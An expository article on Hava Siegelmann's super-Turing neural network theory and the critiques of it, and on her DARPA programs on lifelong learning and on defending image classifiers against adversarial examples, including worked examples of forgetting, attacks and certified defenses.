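# Hava Siegelmann's DARPA programs on lifelong learning and adversarial robustness

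## Siegelmann's theory of computation beyond the Turing limit, 1992 to 2016

Hava Siegelmann is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who works on neural networks and models of the brain. She earned her doctorate at Rutgers University in 1993 under the mathematician Eduardo Sontag, with the dissertation *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*. She held a post at the Technion in Haifa before moving to Massachusetts. UMass Amherst credits her as a co-inventor of support vector clustering, a method that sorts unlabeled data into groups by drawing closed contours around them. From July 2016 to 2020 she was a program manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. There she created Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), a program announced in 2017 on systems that keep learning after deployment. She also created Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception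 (GARD), a program announced in 2019 on defenses against inputs designed to fool a model.

A DARPA program manager is a specialist on a fixed term who designs a research program, chooses the teams and directs the funding. The universities, companies and laboratories that DARPA pays to do the research are called "performers". A manager's scientific convictions can therefore shape what a group of laboratories works on for years. Siegelmann formed hers in the 1990s, when she and Sontag proved that certain idealized neural networks can solve problems that no ordinary computer can. The proofs hold, but there is a long dispute over whether they imply anything about a machine that someone could build.

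### Turing machines and neural networks

Alan Turing described his machine in 1936 as a model of a person who calculates by following fixed rules. It has a control unit with a finite number of states and an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol or a blank. At every step, the machine reads the symbol under its head. That symbol and the machine's current state determine what it writes, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. When the machine reaches a halting state, the tape holds the output.

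Given enough time and tape, a Turing machine can run any program that a modern computer can run. But Turing proved that no such machine can decide, for every program, whether the program will halt or run forever. The Church–Turing thesis, in its original sense, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could compute by following rules. Siegelmann disputes a bolder version, which extends the claim to every physical device.

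A neural network consists of simple units, each of which holds a number, its activation, and passes it on to other units. Every connection between units has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training means adjusting the weights, usually over many examples, until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. In a recurrent network the units feed back into one another, so that the network's state carries over from step to step. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, gave such a network a fixed number of units, N, and a fixed number of input lines, M. Unit i computes its next activation by the rule

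x_i(t+1) = σ( Σ_j a_ij x_j(t) + Σ_j b_ij u_j(t) + c_i )

Here the x_j are the activations of all the units at step t, the u_j are the inputs, and a_ij, b_ij and c_i are the weights. The function σ changes any sum below 0 to 0 and any sum above 1 to 1, and leaves values in between unchanged. The network receives its input and produces its output as strings of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time.

The weights in this model are fixed, so the network does not learn. The theorems concern which problems a network could solve with some choice of weights, whether or not training would find them. The range of solvable problems depends on what kind of number a weight may be.

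With integer weights, σ returns only 0 or 1, so a network of N units has at most 2^N different states. It is therefore a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. A finite automaton can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but not whether a string of any length contains as many 0s as 1s, because the count may exceed its number of states. The problems it can solve are the "regular languages" (a language here is a set of strings, and a machine recognizes it by answering yes to exactly those strings). The equivalence goes back to the logician Stephen Kleene (Costa and Leong, 2013, *The ARNN model relativises P = NP and P ≠ NP*).

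### A stack inside one number

Rational weights (fractions) are enough to give the network the full power of a Turing machine. This is surprising at first, because a Turing machine's tape is unlimited while the network's number of units is fixed. Siegelmann and Sontag solved this problem by storing the tape in the digits of the units' activations.

Cut the tape at the head. The part to the left and the part to the right each behave like a stack, a store in which only the top symbol is within reach. If a stack holds the symbols w_1, w_2, w_3 and so on, from the top down, the network represents it by the single number

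q = Σ_i (2w_i + 1)/4^i

This encoding writes each 0 as the base-4 digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, so the stack 101 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. To read the top symbol, a unit computes σ(4q − 2). For 55/64, 4q − 2 is 23/16, which σ cuts to 1, the top symbol. To remove that 1, a unit computes 4q − 3, which leaves 7/16 = 1/4 + 3/16, the encoding of the remaining stack, 01. To remove a 0, the network subtracts 1 instead of 3. Adding a symbol reverses this arithmetic, so q/4 + 1/4 puts a 0 on top and q/4 + 3/4 puts a 1 on top.

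The purpose of these digits is to leave a gap between stacks with 0 on top, whose values are always below 1/2, and stacks with 1 on top, whose values are at least 3/4. In ordinary binary, 0.1000 and 0.0111 are close together although their first digits differ, and the distance between such pairs approaches zero as the strings get longer. A unit whose response changes gradually, as σ does, could not distinguish them in one step.

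Every operation here is a weighted sum followed by a cutoff, which is what a unit computes. Another group of units acts as the control. In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), Siegelmann and Sontag used just under 100,000 units for a universal machine, which can run any program. The 1992 construction used 1,058 and took about four network steps for each step of the Turing machine. Siegelmann later gave a count of 886.

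### One weight, endless advice

The stack code allows infinitely many digits. Suppose all computer programs are listed in order, and h_i is 1 if the i-th program halts and 0 if it does not. The sum Σ_i (2h_i + 1)/4^i is then a definite real number between 0 and 1. A network that has this number as a weight can determine whether program n halts by loading the number into a unit, stripping off the first n − 1 symbols, and reading the next one.

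In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Siegelmann and Sontag showed that networks with real weights, running in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length n), can solve exactly the problems in the class P/poly. These are the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time if it also receives an advice string for each input length. All inputs of length n share the same advice, whose length may grow only polynomially with n. There are 2^n binary inputs of length n, so the advice cannot list all the answers. But the advice need not be computable, so P/poly includes some uncomputable problems. For example, if the n-th question of an uncomputable problem is written as a string of n ones, there is only one question of each length, and one bit of advice is enough to give its answer.

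Their proof uses circuits, which can also define this class. Each problem in the class has an infinite series of logic circuits that solve it, one for each input length. Siegelmann and Sontag encoded the series in a single weight in base 9, using 0, 2, 4 and 6 to describe gates and 8 to mark the start of each circuit. A sub-network of 16 units shifts the digits off one by one and counts the 8s until it reaches the circuit for the input's length. Another sub-network, of fewer than 1,000 units, then runs that circuit. All the other weights can be rational. Given exponential time, the network can recognize every language, since one weight can hold a complete table of answers and the network has time to search it.

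Siegelmann's networks can answer questions about halting that ordinary computers cannot, but they probably cannot solve the hardest scheduling or routing problems quickly, which is a more practical limit. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that if their networks could solve in polynomial time every problem that guessing networks can, the "polynomial hierarchy" would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists believe that this hierarchy of problem classes has infinitely many distinct levels.

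### The *Science* article and Davis's objection

Siegelmann (1995) brought the result to a wide audience in *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit*, an article in *Science*. She went further than the theorems, proposing that the Church–Turing thesis might not give "the whole picture" of physical computation, and offered a chaotic system, the analog shift map, as a "possibly realizable" model. The system acts on a string of symbols containing a dot. At each step it looks at a few symbols near the dot, replaces part of the string according to a table, and shifts the dot. One entry in the table may be infinitely long. Siegelmann proved that the map and the real-weight network can simulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown.

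For a physical picture, Siegelmann adapted an idea from the physicist Cristopher Moore, in which a particle bounces among curved mirrors and its position encodes the string. The system needs only a finite number of mirrors, and the shape of the first one the particle hits encodes all the advice.

The logician Martin Davis objected, in Costa and Leong's paraphrase, that Siegelmann "has put in the system exactly the information she wants to extract". On this view, the network can give an uncomputable answer because it was given an uncomputable number as a weight. Such a weight would be what theorists since Turing have called an oracle, an outside source that supplies answers the machine could not work out, and a Turing machine with the same oracle would do just as well.

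Siegelmann and Sontag had anticipated part of this. They meant their real-valued weights to represent quantities such as resistances and friction coefficients, which affect how a system behaves whether or not anyone can measure or compute them. *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann, 2003) makes the same point using the planets, whose orbits depend on the exact value of the gravitational constant, not on our estimate of it.

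This only half answers Davis. Nature may contain uncomputable constants; if physical quantities really are real numbers, almost all of them would be uncomputable. But an arbitrary uncomputable number would not help, because the weight must encode which programs halt, and nobody could select such a weight without already having the answers. Costa and Leong, who call the classification of these networks meritorious, likewise argue that a system with real-valued parameters might behave in ways no Turing machine can simulate, but that this does not mean anyone can set the parameters to compute beyond the Turing limit.

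In 1997, Siegelmann, José Balcázar and Ricard Gavaldà showed that there are infinitely many levels of computational power between networks with rational weights and those with unrestricted real weights, and that a network's level increases with the amount of information its weights contain. This result fits Davis's reading well because it measures how much the oracle contributes.

Davis (2006), in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, also argued that no amount of output could establish that a machine prints an uncomputable sequence. At any moment, observers have seen only finitely many outputs, and every finite sequence is also the beginning of some computable one.

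### Precision and noise

Siegelmann's best-known answer to the criticism that her networks need infinite precision is a lemma from the 1994 paper that "linear precision suffices". For a run of T steps, only about the first T bits of each weight and activation (up to a constant factor) affect the result. An error in an activation can grow at each step by at most a fixed factor K, which depends on the size of the network and of its weights, so after T steps it has grown by a factor of at most K^T. If the error started out well below K^(−T), the output is still correct, and writing a number that accurately takes about T × log₂ K bits.

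The lemma is right, and it explains why the networks' polynomial-time power stops at P/poly, since a circuit can simulate a network that needs only a limited number of bits. It gives weaker support to the claim that such a machine could exist. To read the thousandth symbol from the weight in the halting example, that weight must be accurate to about 2,000 bits, or 600 decimal digits. Physicists know the best-measured constants of nature to about a dozen digits. For a run of any given length, a rational weight with enough digits gives the same result as the real one. A super-Turing network therefore differs from a Turing machine only over runs of unlimited length, which require unlimited precision.

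In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen studied networks that lack this precision. They let a random disturbance shift the network's state at every step and required only that the final answer be right with some fixed probability above one half. They proved that under any reasonable noise of this kind, however small, the network can recognize only regular languages, even with unlimited time and arbitrary real weights. Networks with integer weights have the same limit.

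Sontag, who had proved the original theorems with Siegelmann, found with Maass in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that common kinds of noise do worse damage. Under Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, there is always some small chance that the disturbance carries the network from its current state to almost any other. Each step therefore erases a fixed share of the remaining difference between two histories. After r steps, where r depends on the noise and the required reliability, too little difference remains to act on, and the network's answer depends only on the last r symbols it read. Such a network cannot even recognize the strings that begin with 0, because the first symbol of a long string is not among the last r.

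These theorems undo the Turing-machine result as well as the super-Turing one, because a stack encoded in a single activation also needs more and more digits as it grows. Ordinary computers avoid this problem by adding a memory cell for each new symbol. Each cell only has to distinguish 0 from 1, which it can do despite considerable noise.

Siegelmann studied networks with random elements and reported that they keep some of their extra power. Some units behave like coins that come up heads with probability p, where p is a real number. The other units receive only the flips, not p. Even with rational weights everywhere else, these networks can solve problems in a class between P (ordinary polynomial time) and P/poly, because the flips gradually reveal p. Estimating the first k bits of p takes on the order of 4^k flips, so in polynomial time the network can extract only a logarithmic number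 of bits to use as advice.

This theorem about randomness does not answer the objection from noise, because the coins are random but the rest of the network still computes exactly. The uncomputable information has moved from a weight into a probability. Maass and Orponen had already pointed out that models with occasional failures of whole components leave out the small imprecision that affects every analog part all the time. In the 2003 article, Siegelmann acknowledges that richer, continuous noise may reduce a network to regular or even "definite" languages, which depend only on the last few symbols. She and Sontag also concede at the end of their 1994 paper that the work may have no bearing on how the brain thinks, since neurons are usually considered low-precision devices.

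### Weights that change

The 2003 article also contains the idea that mattered most for Siegelmann's later work. If step q of a computation needs only about the first q bits of a weight, a network does not need the whole weight at the start and could learn bit q just in time for step q. Siegelmann took this as a second way to read her theory, as a contrast between static machines and machines that learn, and concluded that systems "adapting on a continuum" provably outperform the static digital model.

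Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) proved the idea in *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks are "plastic", meaning that the weights, the connections and even the number of units may change from step to step. These networks have the same power as fixed networks with real weights, P/poly in polynomial time, even if every weight is always rational. Switching a weight between two values is enough. In the halting example, a single weight can be 1 at step i if program i halts and 0 if it does not. The network then receives the advice one bit per step, instead of reading it from the digits of one number.

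Cabessa and Siegelmann's construction avoids the infinitely precise numbers that drew the oldest complaint against the theory, but its extra power depends on allowing the weights to change in any pattern. If a program could calculate those changes, a Turing machine could run it alongside the network, work out each weight as an exact fraction, and reproduce every step. For the network to compute more than a Turing machine can, the pattern of change must therefore be uncomputable. This raises Davis's question again, now about where the pattern comes from.

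The uncomputable information cannot come from an ordinary learning algorithm, since an algorithm is by definition something a Turing machine can run. Changes driven by experience do not help either, unless the experience itself contains uncomputable information, in which case an ordinary computer given the same data could use it equally well. Random changes would almost certainly form an uncomputable sequence, but they would not reveal which programs halt.

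Popular accounts can easily lose this distinction. Classical computers can take in new information and use it to get better at solving problems, as neural networks on digital chips do with finite-precision arithmetic, well inside the Turing limit. Yet Innovation Toronto's *The Super Turing model yields an exponentially greater repertoire of behaviors* relays Siegelmann's contrast between her model and classical computers, which supposedly can't do this. There may be excellent reasons to want a machine that keeps learning while it is in use, and Siegelmann would give several when she invoked super-Turing computation in support of L2M. But they have to come from what such machines do in practice, because the theorem on changing weights provides none.

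## Lifelong Learning Machines and the case against frozen AI, 2016 to 2019

In July 2016, while on leave from UMass Amherst, Siegelmann joined DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office (MTO), which funds hardware research. DARPA's staff biography from that time, *Dr. Hava Siegelmann*, lists "life-long learning" first among the subjects she meant to build programs on. She later told UMass Amherst that her job included keeping the United States "on top in AI".

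DARPA announced L2M on March 16, 2017, as a four-year program, and introduced the research teams in May 2018. Although the program was about learning algorithms, it was run from a hardware office. DARPA spokesman Jared Adams explained in FedScoop's *DARPA wants to teach machines to handle new situations* that L2M sought new circuit architectures for machines that learn on the fly. In a 2020 interview with Federal News Network, Siegelmann said that existing AI chips multiply matrices quickly, but lifelong learning would need hardware that supports change. Most of the work was still software, and after about two years she moved to the Information Innovation Office (I2O), which handles DARPA's software research.

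### The argument for learning in use

Siegelmann's case for the program appears in the announcement, DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), and she repeated it with little change for years. As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Once a machine-learning system is in use, it is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change.
2. Nobody can foresee every situation the system will meet.
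3. Retraining the system offline for each new situation does not scale.
4. Therefore, systems that work in the real world must learn while they are in use.

Siegelmann's usual example was the self-driving car. Suppose a car trained on little snow data slides on an icy bend. Because its weights are fixed, it will brake the same way and slide again the next day. In *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, her slides for a July 2018 talk, she imagined a user complaining that the machine "keeps making the same mistakes over and over". A car built on L2M's methods would improve each time it drove on snow.

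DARPA's claim about frozen systems was largely right for the deep networks of 2017, but too broad. Wright (2017), in *DARPA Broad Agency Announcement*, reported the agency's view that AI systems "have no ability to learn from data input during execution time". But some spam filters and advertising systems were already adjusting their weights as new data came in.

A network with fixed weights can still learn. By Siegelmann and Sontag's own theorem, a recurrent network with fixed rational weights can run any program, and a learning algorithm is a program. The network would keep what it learned in the activations of its units. Large language models do something similar on a modest scale when they pick up a pattern from a few examples in a user's message. What they learn this way is lost once the message is gone, unless something stores it, so Siegelmann had a point about lasting improvement.

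A model can handle some situations it did not meet in training, because it is trained to generalize. When it fails, learning in use helps only if the situation recurs and the system gets some signal that it went wrong. Snow is a favorable case because the road may be icy again tomorrow, and the car can use its sensors to compare the path it intended with the path it took. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian, however, may get no signal until the collision.

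The claim about retraining is the most important to the argument and has the least evidence. "This approach is just not scalable," Siegelmann said in the announcement, but DARPA gave no figures there. A carmaker can collect recordings from its cars while they stay in use, train a new version in a data center, test it, and send it to every car. The whole fleet then benefits from one round of training, whereas a car that learns alone can learn only from the roads it drives.

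The premise is more convincing for military uses. According to FedScoop, DARPA argued in its call for proposals that taking a system offline is "expensive and time-consuming" and can disrupt a mission. An aircraft out of radio contact cannot wait for the next release when its opponent has just changed tactics. This is a good reason to want some systems to learn while in use, but it does not show that every real-world system needs to.

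### Catastrophic forgetting

The main obstacle to letting a deployed network keep training is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of an earlier skill when a network is trained on a new task. It can occur even in a model with two weights.

Let the network compute y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 1), and the weights (0.5, 0.5) do this exactly. Task B is to output −1 for the input (1, 0), but the same weights give 0.5, which is 1.5 too high.

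The network then trains on B alone. The standard method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. The second input is 0 in task B, so w_2 stays at 0.5 while w_1 falls to −1. The network now answers B correctly, but its answer to A has dropped from 1 to −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

Two weights are enough to solve both tasks. Task A requires w_1 + w_2 = 1 and task B requires w_1 = −1, so the weights (−1, 2) satisfy both. Training on B alone cannot find them because B's data contain no information about w_2. The same problem occurs in a large network across millions of weights, many of which are used for several skills.

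One remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the training on a new one. If the network at (−1, 0.5) retrains on A and corrects its error of 1.5, splitting the correction equally, the weights become (−0.25, 1.25). Correcting B again gives (−1, 1.25), and the error on A is now 0.75. Each further round halves that error, so the weights approach (−1, 2). But the network must store or regenerate examples of A, and a system with a thousand old skills must keep rehearsing all of them. Retraining offline on the full data set is the extreme form of replay, so the computation it requires grows with everything the system has already learned.

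Protecting the old weights has a different drawback. If the network locks w_1 because A depends on it, it can never learn B, since only w_1 affects B's answer. A subtler rule would allow only changes that preserve A's answer, so w_2 would rise by as much as w_1 falls. This would take the weights straight from (0.5, 0.5) to (−1, 2). But any further change would then alter the answer to A or B, so the network generally could not learn a third task while preserving both.

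Researchers call this tension the balance between stability and plasticity. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022), a paper on agents that play the strategy game StarCraft II, describes lifelong learning as minimizing forgetting while maximizing the capacity to learn.

Training a network on new information overwrites its weights. The old training data survive if somebody has kept them, and replay depends on that. DARPA's publicity sometimes misidentified what was lost. In *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019), the agency wrote that adding new information "overwrites the existing training set".

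### The program and its first teams

L2M had two technical areas. Teams in one built complete learning systems and their components, and demonstrated them in software or on a physical machine. Teams in the other studied how living things learn and tried to turn those mechanisms into algorithms. FedScoop reported that DARPA wanted ideas from simpler animals and organisms with no brain, as well as from the human brain. DARPA excluded proposals that would only slightly improve existing methods.

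Siegelmann's 2018 slides list five capabilities that an L2M system should have. "Continual learning" means learning during operation from data that do not arrive as independent samples from one fixed source. For example, a car may drive through a month of summer and then a week of snow. "Adaptation to new tasks" means applying old skills to new situations without losing them. "Goal-driven perception" means choosing what to attend to according to the system's mission. "Selective plasticity" means balancing stability and change, including judging when to learn at all. "Safety and monitoring" means behaving correctly while continuing to change.

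By March 2019 DARPA counted 30 groups working under grants and contracts of different sizes. Several of the first approaches directly addressed forgetting. Bruce McNaughton's team at the University of California, Irvine, drew on a widely held theory that the hippocampus records new episodes quickly and replays them, partly during sleep, to the cortex, which learns slowly. An artificial system with a fast and a slow store might be able to learn something new without immediately disturbing what it has already learned.

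Jeff Clune's team at the University of Wyoming wanted context to determine which part of a network is active and can change. In the two-weight example, this would mean giving task B its own copy of w_1. That avoids the interference, but the system must then identify the current task, and it needs more weights as tasks are added.

Other groups' work had less to do with forgetting. A team at Tufts University studied how salamanders regenerate, hoping to make robots that could alter their structure after being damaged. At UMass Amherst, Erik Learned-Miller proposed an agent that, when idle, practices on tasks it has created, so that it can learn without labeled examples.

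DARPA singled out an early result from Hod Lipson's group at Columbia University in *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018). In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained a network to output its own weights, just as a quine is a program that prints its own source code. This is difficult because every training step changes the weights, and therefore the correct answer. When Chang and Lipson gave the network a second task, they found a trade-off between how well it did that task and how well it reproduced itself.

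It is hard to see how this helps with lifelong learning, because a network that has learned task B and forgotten task A could still report its current weights perfectly. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) adds that outside machinery trains and copies such a network, so it hardly replicates itself. Lipson's work on robots that model their own bodies, which he presented alongside Siegelmann's slides, was closer to L2M's aims. Such a robot moves about, uses the data to learn how its body behaves, and plans with the resulting model. It can reuse the model for a new task, and if it is damaged, it can relearn the model and continue the same task.

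### The limb that taught itself to walk

In March 2019 DARPA publicized a robotic leg from the University of Southern California that could learn a walking task "after only five minutes of 'unstructured play'". Marjaninejad, Urbina-Meléndez and colleagues describe the method in *Autonomous Functional Locomotion in a Tendon-Driven Limb via Limited Experience* (2018). The leg has two joints, and three motors move it by pulling on tendons. It is awkward to control because many combinations of tension produce nearly the same movement.

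For five minutes the motors receive random commands while sensors record what the joints do. A neural network then learns the inverse map, from a desired movement to the motor commands that would produce it. Next, an algorithm picks ten numbers that define a cyclic movement, the network translates it into motor commands, and the leg repeats it twenty times over a treadmill. The reward is the distance the belt moves. The algorithm tries random movements until one pushes the belt at least 64 millimeters, then searches near the best movement so far for up to fifteen more attempts.

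All fifteen runs passed 64 millimeters, after a median of either 15 or 24 attempts (the paper gives both figures). The median best result was 188 millimeters over twenty steps, or about 9 millimeters a step. A carriage held the leg up throughout, so the leg did not have to balance. The five minutes also cover only the random movement that came before practice.

The network learned quickly on difficult hardware, with no prior model of the leg. It also improved on movements it had not practiced. After thirty training movements in the air, its median squared error on thirty unfamiliar ones fell 75 percent, from about 337 to 83.

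The leg experiment is weaker evidence that L2M was solving its central problem. After each attempt, the algorithm added the new recordings to all the earlier ones and computed a new inverse map from the whole collection. This is full replay, which is easy with a few minutes of data but which Siegelmann said could not scale. Marjaninejad and colleagues did not test whether the leg retained one task while learning another.

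### Machines that change their programs

Siegelmann presented L2M as an application of her theory of computation. On a 2018 slide, she wrote that Turing machines "change output based on input", while super-Turing machines "change program based on inputs". The slogan goes back to *Turing on Super-Turing and Adaptivity* (Siegelmann, 2013), where she called any system that can adapt its program "beyond Turing".

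Taken literally, this is wrong. An ordinary computer stores its program in the same memory as its data, so a program can overwrite its own instructions, and programmers in the 1950s often wrote programs that did. A universal Turing machine's tape also holds the program it runs, so the machine can alter that program. Training a neural network on a laptop is a milder case, since the weights change but the rule for changing them stays the same.

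Siegelmann had already replied to this in the 2013 article by distinguishing adaptive systems from "self-updating Turing machines", whose update instructions are all written in advance. She argued that an adaptive system in a changing environment keeps turning into a different Turing machine, so no single one can simulate it. But the learning algorithms that L2M's teams wrote were themselves update instructions written in advance. The systems' experience wasn't written in advance, but a Turing machine can take it as input. As long as a computable rule leads from each machine in the series to the next, one universal machine can run them all.

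The theorem on changing weights does not support the slogan, because it requires an uncomputable pattern of change, as Cabessa and Siegelmann acknowledge. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) adds that in an earlier version of the proof, the changing weights are supplied from outside as a ready-made advice string, rather than produced by the network or by feedback with an environment. The theorem therefore does not describe a machine that learns from experience.

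Siegelmann also wrote on the slides that changing any one of four properties of Turing machines she listed, including determinism, leads to super-Turing computation. This conflicts with the 2013 article, where she explained that adding a fair coin gives only BPP, the class of problems that a Turing machine with random choices can solve quickly and reliably, and that "BPP is a Turing class."

The slogan does describe a real difference in engineering. The makers of a product whose weights are fixed at the factory know what they have released. If the weights change with what the product encounters after release, the makers need a way to prevent forgetting, hardware that can store updates safely, and a way to check what the product has become. None of this requires a new kind of computation. *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022) reports that HRL Laboratories,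 one of the performers, tested its L2M system of that name in a driving simulator; both the system and the simulator were ordinary software.

### Safety in a system that goes on changing

Siegelmann told Federal News Network that the problem L2M set out to solve was "really the safety issue that we have with AI today". But a system that keeps learning while in use creates new risks, and DARPA planned for some of them from the start. Its 2017 announcement required systems to stay within predetermined limits that they cannot override. DARPA also asked for ways to monitor a system's behavior, restrict how far it can adapt, and intervene when necessary.

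HRL's system shows what such safeguards might look like. A "reflex" module monitors the controller and takes over its actions when it detects an emergency. An "instinct" network, trained beforehand, steers a simulated robot away from hazards while another network learns the task. Safeguards that rely on learned detectors can fail, and Pilly gives examples from video game trials in which a detector missed a coming "death event" or raised a false alarm.

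A fixed limit outside the learning part is more dependable. If separate code caps a car's speed, engineers can test the cap before release and rely on it afterwards, whatever the car learns. But a speed cap is much easier to write than a rule against misreading a pedestrian's intentions. Siegelmann's premise that nobody can foresee every situation also implies that nobody can foresee every limit the system will need.

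Testing before release is also less informative for a system that keeps learning. Suppose engineers test a frozen model on 3,000 randomly chosen drives and it never fails. They can then say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 drives of that kind. (In general, the bound is about 3/n for n tests without a failure.) The bound applies only to the model they tested. In the two-weight example, the network passes its test on task A at release, but learning B changes its weights, and it then gets A wrong.

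Engineers could instead test the learning process by putting many copies through simulated lifetimes and examining how each turns out. That is much more work, because the result can depend on the order of the experiences as well as their content, and just ten tasks can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Engineers could also repeat the old tests after each update and undo any update that fails. This would catch the failure on A if somebody had kept a test for it. It would also bring back part of the cycle of retraining and approval that L2M was supposed to replace, although a computer might run it automatically.

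A fleet makes the problem harder. Identical cars with frozen models share the same faults, so the findings from one crash apply to all of them. But if each car learns separately, their models diverge, and one car's record is a poor guide to how another will behave. Anyone who can control a learning car's sensor input can also influence what it learns.

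## GARD and the defense of AI against deception, 2019 to 2026

Freezing a model's weights stops an attacker from changing what it has learned, but the attacker can still look for inputs that the model already gets wrong. Siegelmann's second program, GARD, addressed this problem. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she said that in deploying machine learning "we've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". The announcement gave the example of a visually altered stop sign. A person would still read it correctly, but a machine-learning system took it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A self-driving car that acted on this reading would accelerate through the junction.

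DARPA argued that existing defenses protected only against the attacks they were built for. Siegelmann said machine learning had to be "safe and incapable of being deceived", and she wanted broad defenses modeled on the immune system, which remembers the attacks it defeats and responds better the next time.

The charge of neglect fits the companies deploying machine learning better than it fits researchers. Battista Biggio's group and a Google team had published attacks around 2013, according to Communications of the ACM, and by 2019 there were dozens of attacks and defenses. The goal is also impossible if taken literally, because no classifier can tell a decoy from a real tank by their camera images if those images are identical. A more realistic aim is to remove the mistakes that a person looking at the same picture would not make.

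### How a small change fools a model

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard definition, the attacker has an input x with correct answer y and looks for the change δ that solves

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, L measures its error, and ε is the largest change allowed. The size ‖δ‖ can be either the largest change to any single pixel or the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

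A linear model shows why small changes can be enough to alter a model's answer. Suppose the model multiplies 1,000 inputs by weights of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is positive. An attacker may change each input by 0.1. If the attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, every change reduces the total by 0.001, and together they reduce it by 1.0. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, and typically shift the total by only √1000 × 0.001, or about 0.03.

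A stop sign with a score of 0.5 would therefore still be recognized practically every time under random noise of this size, but not under the attack. The chance that random noise would match the attack is 1 in 2^1000, so ordinary testing can easily miss this weakness.

A deep network behaves roughly like a linear model close to any input. An attacker can calculate how the error responds to each pixel with the same method used in training, but changes the input instead of the weights. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the error, and trims the total change back to ε whenever it exceeds that limit.

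After leaving DARPA, Siegelmann told Communications of the ACM that the vulnerability is intrinsic to deep networks because they all learn by backpropagation, which passes errors back through the layers. But the linear model above has no hidden layers and is vulnerable no matter how its weights were chosen, so giving up deep learning would not be enough to remove the problem.

### Why published defenses kept failing

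The leading defense in 2019 was adversarial training, in which developers attack the model with altered inputs during training and teach it the right answers. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described this as promising but slow. More seriously, the method protected only against changes that were small by one chosen measure.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested image classifiers against five types of attack, including recoloring and slight spatial distortion. They counted an answer as right only if it stayed correct under all five. A model trained against changes with a limit per pixel scored 0.5 percent, and one trained against changes of limited overall length scored 12.3 percent. They trained a third model against changes that another neural network rated as hard to see, and it scored 32.5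 percent without having trained on any of the five attacks. The result supports Siegelmann's complaint about narrow defenses, although the broader defense still failed on about two thirds of the images.

Many other defenses failed because their designers had tested them only against attackers who ignored the defense. Compressing an image as a JPEG, for example, can smooth away an attacker's pattern, and the rounding blocks the calculation an attacker would use to find a better one. But the attacker can run the compression and then calculate the next step as if compression had left the image unchanged, which is often accurate enough.

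In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) tested defenses for object detectors, which locate and name the things in a picture, against attackers who did and did not take the defense into account. The attacks used adversarial patches, small areas in which the attacker can change the pixels without limit, much like a printed sticker. Detectors were scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed objects and false detections. A 100-by-100-pixel patch cut an undefended detector's score from 49.0 to 14.4. JPEG compression raised the score to 37.2 when the attacker ignored the compression, but only to 18.0 when the attacker took it into account.

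An adaptive attack is one designed around a particular defense. The defender has to commit to a design first, and the attacker can then study it for as long as necessary. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that simple attacks by someone with full knowledge of the model broke most existing defenses that clean up an image before classifying it.

### What a guarantee can cover

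A certified defense ends this contest within stated limits, because it comes with a proof that no alteration up to a given size can change the model's answer. One widely used method is randomized smoothing. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and lets the model classify each copy. The most common answer wins. If that answer has probability p, no change to the original image with an overall length below

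R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can replace it with another. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the images that get the winning answer from all the others. If 99 percent of the noisy copies fall on the winning side, the original lies 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, and the attacker has to move it that far before the winning answer's share drops to one half. A proof shows that no other shape of boundary lets the attacker succeed with a smaller change.

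The guarantee is that the answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong. The defender must also estimate p by sampling. Even if every noisy copy gets the same answer, the defender needs nearly 700 of them to establish with 99.9 percent confidence that p is at least 0.99.

The certified changes are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 0.02 to each of the 3,072 values in a color image of 32 by 32 pixels. Turning a black patch of 5 by 5 pixels white changes 75 values by 1 each, a distance of √75, or about 8.7. That exceeds the radius, so the guarantee does not cover a sticker on a stop sign.

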